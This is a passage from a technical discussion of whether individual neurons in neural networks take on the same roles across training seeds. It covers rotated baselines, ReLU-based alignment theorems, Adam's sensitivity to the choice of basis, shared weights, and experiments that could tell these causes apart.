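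The rotated baseline is weak because its units have differently shaped distributions from the native neurons. Each native neuron is a single ReLU unit, with many zeros and a tail of positive values, and this shared shape helps two neurons correlate. Each rotated unit is a mixture of many neurons, so its distribution looks more like a Gaussian. Randomly rotated post-activations also generally include negative values, which a ReLU layer can't produce.

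We can estimate the effect for Gaussian pre-activations with a mean of zero. Let r be the correlation between two neurons before the ReLU. For a mixture, let r be the correlation between the target neuron's pre-activation and the same mixture of pre-activations. After the ReLU, the correlations are approximately:

| r | Two ReLU neurons | A ReLU neuron and a mixture of many |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
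| 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.59 |

The native score is higher in every row, even though the calculation doesn't give the two networks the same axes. The effect is small when the neurons correlate weakly, so it can't explain a layer where the native score is three times the rotated one. It could be substantial in layers with high scores. The highest scores for VGG16, 0.746 and 0.599, differ by about as much as the two values in the last row. If Kapoor and colleagues recorded activations after the ReLU, as their explanation assumes, some of the difference in high-scoring layers may be an artifact.

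Rotating the pre-activations solves this problem. A researcher can compare native and rotated pre-activations directly, since both are linear functions of the layer's input, or apply the activation function after the rotation, so that every baseline unit is also a single nonlinear unit. The residual stream does not need this correction.

### Adding untrained networks to the rotated test

Untrained networks are still a useful control if they get a rotated baseline of their own. This requires four scores, and most of the studies report only some of them:

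| Study | Trained, native | Trained, rotated | Untrained, native | Untrained, rotated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Khosla and Williams | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| De Varda and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With all four scores, one can subtract the rotated score from the native score both before and after training. If the native score is already higher before training, the architecture or the measurement must be responsible. In Pythia's residual stream, the difference was close to zero before training, so nearly all of the final difference developed as the models learned. For the image networks, one score is missing, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from learning and how much from comparing ReLU units with mixtures of them.

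## Judging what agreement across seeds confirms

By the symmetry argument, networks trained from independent starts should show no more agreement than the rotated baseline if the architecture, the optimizer and the distribution of starting weights treat all rotated versions of a layer alike. If a comparison across seeds reliably shows more agreement, at least one of these premises is false.

Comparing networks trained from different seeds does not identify what causes the agreement. An elementwise activation function, Adam's separate step size for each parameter, a penalty on neural activity, or a frozen layer copied into both networks could produce it, alone or in combination.

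A lack of agreement, however, does not show that the axes are arbitrary. In an untrained layer with Gaussian weights W, the ReLU makes the neuron axes special. But the rotated weights OW have exactly the same distribution as W, so rotating the pre-activations does not change the expected agreement with another untrained network. After training, special axes can still fail to agree across seeds if there are far more useful features than neurons. If each run gave its 100 neurons a random selection from a million equally useful features, two runs would share only 0.01 features on average.

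Agreement can also occur without special axes. Suppose we train two linear networks with SGD from the same starting weights, but show them the data in different orders. Each neuron will probably resemble its counterpart in the other network, since both networks started with the same orientation. If we rotated the hidden layer of one network before training, it would learn just as well, but the agreement would drop to the baseline.

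All four combinations are therefore possible:

| Special axes? | Agreement above the rotated baseline? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Convolutional ReLU layers of image classifiers with different seeds |
| Yes | No | Untrained ReLU layers with independent Gaussian weights |
| No | Yes | Linear networks trained with SGD from the same starting weights |
| No | No | Residual streams trained from independent starts with no source of special axes |

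### Why a ReLU can force two networks to share axes

Yamins and Nayebi offer a mathematical reason to expect the combination in the top row. They study why artificial networks resemble each other and the brain, and distinguish two degrees of resemblance. Two layers are weakly aligned if an affine map (multiplying by a matrix and adding a constant) converts one network's pre-activations into the other's without merging different points. They are strongly aligned if each neuron's pre-activation is a multiple of one neuron's pre-activation in the other network. A layer and its rotated copy are weakly aligned but generally not strongly aligned.

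Their first theorem, discussed earlier in connection with rotated layers, applies to two networks that are weakly aligned at the pre-activations of two adjacent layers, with a ReLU in between. A neuron counts as used if the data switch it on and off and the next layer uses its output. If no two used neurons in the same network switch on and off at exactly the same place, then every used neuron has a partner in the other network.

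We can see the mechanism with two neurons. Let network A have pre-activations z₁ and z₂, and let its next layer compute ReLU(z₁) + 2·ReLU(z₂). Network B has the same pre-activations rotated by 45 degrees, so its neurons receive (z₁ − z₂)/√2 and (z₁ + z₂)/√2. Now take three inputs with z₂ = 1 and let z₁ increase in equal steps:

```
z₁                              -0.5     0      0.5
A: next layer                    2       2      2.5
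B: first neuron after ReLU       0       0      0
B: second neuron after ReLU      0.35    0.71   1.06
```

Both of B's neurons change in equal steps here, so any weighted sum of them does too. A's next layer stays at 2 and then rises to 2.5, because it has a kink where z₁ crosses zero. An affine map turns equal steps into equal steps, so it cannot convert B's next layer into A's. B could produce a kink at z₁ = 0 only with a neuron whose pre-activation is zero there, which makes that pre-activation a multiple of z₁.

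The proof applies this reasoning to every kink in the layer. In n dimensions, a used neuron's kink lies on a hyperplane. If the two networks are weakly aligned both before and after the ReLU, they must have the same kinks. Two affine functions that are zero on the same hyperplane are multiples of each other.

#### What counts as a match

The factor between matching ReLU neurons can be negative, so the result is weaker than it first appears. For example, one network can compute the larger of two positive numbers a and b as b + ReLU(a − b), and another can compute it as a + ReLU(b − a). For a = 5 and b = 3, both give 5, the first as 3 + 2 and the second as 5 + 0.

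The hidden pre-activations are (b, a − b) in one network and (a, b − a) in the other. Each pair is a linear function of the other, and the outputs are identical, so the theorem applies. The neuron that receives b in the first network and the one that receives a in the second always have positive input, so their nonlinearity is not used, and they don't match. The other two neurons have the same kink at a = b and match with a factor of −1.

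After the ReLU, however, these matching neurons are never active together. If a and b are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the neurons' correlation is −0.5. Pairing neurons by their highest positive post-activation correlation would therefore miss the only axis the theorem guarantees.

#### Hard tasks and imperfect matches

The guaranteed share of matching neurons depends on the task. Let d be the number of neurons in the layer, and let m be the smallest number of used neurons with which any network of the same general design could reach the required loss. At least m/d of the neurons must match. For example, if a task needs at least 300 used neurons in a layer of 512, the theorem guarantees that about 59 percent of the layer's neurons match. If a linear network could solve the task, m is zero and the theorem doesn't guarantee any matches.

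Yamins and Nayebi measure a task's difficulty by m. They argue that m/d is often not tiny in real networks, partly because language models keep improving as they grow, which suggests that the extra neurons are useful. This evidence is indirect, and they propose estimating m/d by pruning neurons or by retraining with narrower layers.

Real networks are also only approximately weakly aligned. A second theorem shows that as two networks approach weak alignment at adjacent layers, the neurons the task requires align arbitrarily closely. But the bound contains constants that have not been calculated for any standard architecture, so we can't yet use a measured linear similarity between two networks to predict how well their neurons should agree.

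Thobani and colleagues compared AlexNet-like networks with different seeds, and Yamins and Nayebi reproduce their measurements. A linear map predicts one network's pre-activations from the other's fairly well, but its post-activations much less well. Yamins and Nayebi take this drop as a sign that the nonlinearity has a substantial effect. It is also a sign that the neurons match only partly. If every neuron were a positive multiple of its partner before the ReLU, it would still be one afterwards, and there would be no drop.

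### From the last layer back to the first

So far the argument assumes weak alignment at two adjacent layers. To explain where it comes from, Yamins and Nayebi start at the end of the network and work backwards, a process they call zippering:

1. Assume that the two networks are weakly aligned at the last layer in the comparison.
2. Write that layer's pre-activations as a weighted sum of the previous layer's neurons. After converting one network's values into the other's coordinates, there are two such sums for the same function:

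   b + Σ vⱼ φ(gⱼ(x)) = b̃ + Σ ṽᵢ φ(g̃ᵢ(x)),

   where φ is the activation function and the gⱼ and g̃ᵢ are the pre-activations in the two networks.
3. If only one set of neurons can produce this function, the two sets must match neuron by neuron.
4. The previous layer is then strongly aligned, and therefore also weakly aligned, so the argument can start again from there.

The third step needs the strongest assumptions, because different neurons can sometimes produce the same sum. One counterexample relies on ReLU turning every negative value into 0. The functions x and x − 2·ReLU(−x − 1) differ only where both are negative, so the next layer receives the same input from either one after ReLU is applied. At x = −3, for example, they equal −3 and −7, and ReLU turns both into 0.

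Yamins and Nayebi exclude such cases with two assumptions. The networks must be minimal, which rules out redundant neurons. Their parameters must also be generic, meaning they avoid certain exact coincidences between weights. These coincidences have probability zero for weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution.

But training does not draw weights at random, and it could lead networks towards the exceptions. Yamins and Nayebi see no immediate reason to think it does, but leave the question open.

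#### Training that finds the exceptions

A small experiment shows that training can produce such coincidences. In *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses*, Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) used SGD with weight decay to train autoencoders with 15 ReLU neurons to reproduce points from a round, two-dimensional Gaussian cloud. When the gradient noise was high, the 15 weight vectors collapsed onto four directions, 90 degrees apart. Many neurons became duplicates, which would almost never happen with random weights.

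The four directions form two opposite pairs, and an opposite pair can pass a value through unchanged, because ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t. The kinks cancel, so the output is linear in the input. This leaves no kinks for the theorem to match, and nothing determines which way the four directions point. Their orientation kept drifting during training and differed between runs with different starting weights.

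This task is as easy as possible by the measure m, so the result does not contradict the theorem, but it shows that a ReLU alone does not determine the neurons' directions. The data or the task must also make some arrangements of features better than others, and isotropic Gaussian data has no preferred direction.

Matching neurons between two of these networks would still give fairly high scores. With four evenly spaced directions, every neuron in one network is within 45 degrees of a neuron in the other, and their correlation on this kind of data is at least 0.64. The directions in a randomly rotated layer would not be spaced so evenly. The score could therefore exceed the rotated baseline because both networks space their neurons evenly, even though they share no particular axes.

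### Agreement where no activation function acts

Yamins and Nayebi's conclusions for transformers fit the symmetries of each part. Used neurons in the MLP hidden layers of two weakly aligned models should match. Attention heads should match as whole heads, since the coordinates inside each head remain exchangeable. Residual stream coordinates need not match, because the architecture permits changes of basis that mix them.

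They suggest this explains why Kapoor and colleagues' vision transformers lack clear axis agreement. The proofs cover ReLU and softplus, a smooth relative of ReLU. They expect the result for adjacent layers to carry over to GELU, but the backward argument would need a new proof.

In language models, however, de Varda and colleagues found agreement above the rotated baseline in the residual stream. This is compatible with the theory, under which residual axes can differ across seeds but need not. A kink in the activation function cannot be the direct cause of this agreement, so something else must favour the stream's coordinates. The experiments on outliers make Adam the leading candidate, and separate normalization gains are another.

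*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) tested whether optimizers depend on axes that the architecture treats alike. Each pair of transformers started out differing only by rotations of each head's queries and keys, which leave the output unchanged. With gradient descent, or with a version of Adam that uses one adaptive step size for all weights, each pair stayed matched except for numerical error. With ordinary Adam, the models diverged at the first step. By the end of training, the matrices that determine their attention scores differed by 56 percent in relative size.

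The twins show that Adam responds to axes that make no difference to the model's function, but not that it aligns meaningful features with those axes or aligns the same features with them in every run.

#### Specialized units that depend on training

The specialized neurons that Robinson and Bonner found in vision transformers also lie where no activation function acts. In some of these models, a small set of neurons predicted brain responses as well as the same number of principal components did. Principal components are the perpendicular directions along which a layer's activations vary most, so this is a demanding comparison.

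With the same transformer architecture, self-supervised training and training on images with text both produced more specialized neurons than supervised training on ImageNet labels. If only the architecture mattered, there would be no difference. Robinson and Bonner suspect that the optimizer plays a role, but the comparison does not isolate its effect because such training methods also differ in their data and objectives.

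Outlier coordinates might account for part of the result. If a few coordinates held most of a layer's variance, they would nearly coincide with the leading principal components, and a small set of neurons would perform about as well as those components. The study also compared models with one person's brain responses, not with models trained from other seeds, so it is evidence that special axes exist but not that they recur between training runs.

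### Penalties and shared weights

A regularization penalty on the sum of absolute activations also makes axes special, though ordinary weight decay does not. For a feature of strength 1, the penalty is 1 if a single neuron carries it, but about 1.41 if two neurons carry it equally, with activations of 0.71 each. Neuroscientists study such penalties because neural activity uses energy.

Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth added this kind of penalty to their autoencoders and reduced the gradient noise. The penalty made the code sparse, leaving only four of the 15 neurons active, but those four again pointed in different directions in different runs. Sparse activity therefore doesn't show that runs have converged on the same directions, and neither a penalty nor gradient noise can make runs agree on an orientation if the data have no preferred orientation.

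Shared weights, in contrast, can impose agreement. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, studied what they call neuron identifiability, which is when the same feature lands on the same numbered neuron in every run, without any reordering. They built networks whose effective weights are

F + D ⊙ W.

The matrix W is trainable and starts from different random values in each run. F and D are fixed and the same in every run. F adds a constant to each weight, while D rescales individual weights or switches them off.

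When the entries of F were large, leaving the neurons in their original order gave almost as good a match as the best reordering. When F was zero and D switched off different inputs for different neurons, the features still appeared in different neurons in different runs, even though the equations no longer allowed neurons to be swapped exactly. Bürgin and colleagues explain that when one pixel is switched off for a neuron, correlated pixels can often supply the missing information.

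The number of dimensions along which the data varied also mattered. In networks with 64 hidden neurons and a large F, Bürgin and colleagues averaged the weights of two trained networks without reordering them. If the same features sit on the same neurons, averaging should do little harm. Training accuracy fell by 46.4 percentage points when the data varied along two dimensions, by 15.7 points with eight, and by 6.1 with 32. Each figure comes from only two pairs of networks, but the trend fits their theory. When the data vary along few dimensions, many neurons have fixed weights that act on the data in nearly the same way, so the neurons can easily swap roles.

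Networks with ordinary random seeds do not share an F. But models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint share their starting weights, and networks can also share frozen layers, as in Brown and colleagues' experiment. Agreement in these cases may have little to do with the activation function or the optimizer.

Elementwise activation functions, Adam and activity penalties treat all neurons alike, so they cannot make a curve detector more likely to be neuron 7 than neuron 12. If neurons with the same number in different runs match without reordering, the runs almost certainly share some weights or fixed structure.

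### Shared directions that are not neurons

Networks can learn similar features even when their individual neurons don't match. In *Universal Dimensions of Visual Representation*, Chen and Bonner (2024) examined hundreds of thousands of dimensions in vision networks with different architectures and objectives. They found that the networks represented natural images with a common set of latent dimensions, despite looking very different on the surface. A latent dimension is a direction in activation space that may involve many neurons, so low agreement between neurons is poor evidence that two networks have learned different features.

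In their later paper, *Learning dynamics reveal the natural basis of visual representation* (2026), Chen and Bonner tracked ResNet-50 networks throughout training on ImageNet. They projected activations from earlier epochs onto the principal components of the final network. High-variance components were almost fully developed after one epoch, while some low-variance components settled only in the last epochs. Individual neurons showed no such division into early and late. Chen and Bonner draw a stronger conclusion than in their earlier work, that principal components, rather than neurons, are the natural basis for understanding these networks.

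The results support the narrower conclusion that principal components describe the order of learning better than neurons do. If each neuron mixes many components, it will combine some learned early with others learned late, so neurons will develop in similar ways even if their axes are special for other reasons. The study also didn't compare neurons with random directions. A difference in how the two developed would be evidence that neuron axes are special, even if principal components showed a clearer order than either. Because the study followed learning within networks and did not match neurons between them, it can't show whether the same neurons recur across networks.

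### A neuron can recur without having one meaning

Suppose every training run finds the binary code from the earlier example, in which one neuron responds to French and computer code, and the other to French and chess notation. Each neuron would have a match in every other run with a correlation near 1, but both would be polysemantic. A researcher who looked at a few French examples might call the first one a French neuron, although about half of its activity would come from computer code.

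The feature that activates both neurons might also differ between runs. If it is French in one run and computer code in another, both runs would still have an identical neuron that responds to French and code. The other neuron would respond to French or chess in the first run and to code or chess in the second. If each feature occurs in 1 percent of texts, the correlation between these two neurons is about 0.5. A moderate match can therefore come from two neurons that each respond to a mixture of features and have only one feature in common.

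The theorem on used neurons does not connect recurrence to meaning either. It matches neurons by the location of their kinks, and a kink can be useful to the network without corresponding to anything a person would name. Agreement between seeds may still help choose which neurons to study, because an explanation of a recurring neuron might apply to more than one model. Finding out what the neuron represents requires a separate test against labeled inputs.

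### Evidence that would favour each cause

Several causes could contribute to the same agreement, so the crossed design varies both the activation function and the optimizer. Changing the optimizer gradually can also help. Singh built versions of Adam between one that uses a separate step size for each weight and one that uses a single step size for all weights. If Adam causes the agreement in residual streams, the agreement should shrink as the step sizes become more alike.

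The observations below would each favour one cause over the others, provided that the networks reach the same loss and each comparison has its own rotated baseline:

| Possible cause | Observation that would favour it |
|---|---|
| Activation function | MLP neurons still agree after training with SGD or Muon, but not with an isotropic activation function |
| Optimizer | Agreement in the residual stream falls to the baseline when Adam uses one step size for all weights |
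| Normalization gains | Agreement falls when each normalization layer has a single gain, with the optimizer unchanged |
| Activity penalty | Agreement grows with the strength of the penalty and is absent without it |
| Gradient noise | Agreement changes with the batch size when everything else stays the same |
| Shared structure | Neurons match by number without reordering, and the match disappears when one run gets a new version of the shared part |

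Researchers could also test the effect of the activation function on existing ReLU networks, without new training. If kinks force neurons to match, neurons whose pre-activations often change sign should agree across seeds more than neurons that are almost always active. The comparison should use pre-activations and count negative correlations as matches, because the theorem allows partners with opposite signs. The two groups should also have similar variance and outgoing weights, since a difference in either could affect agreement by itself.
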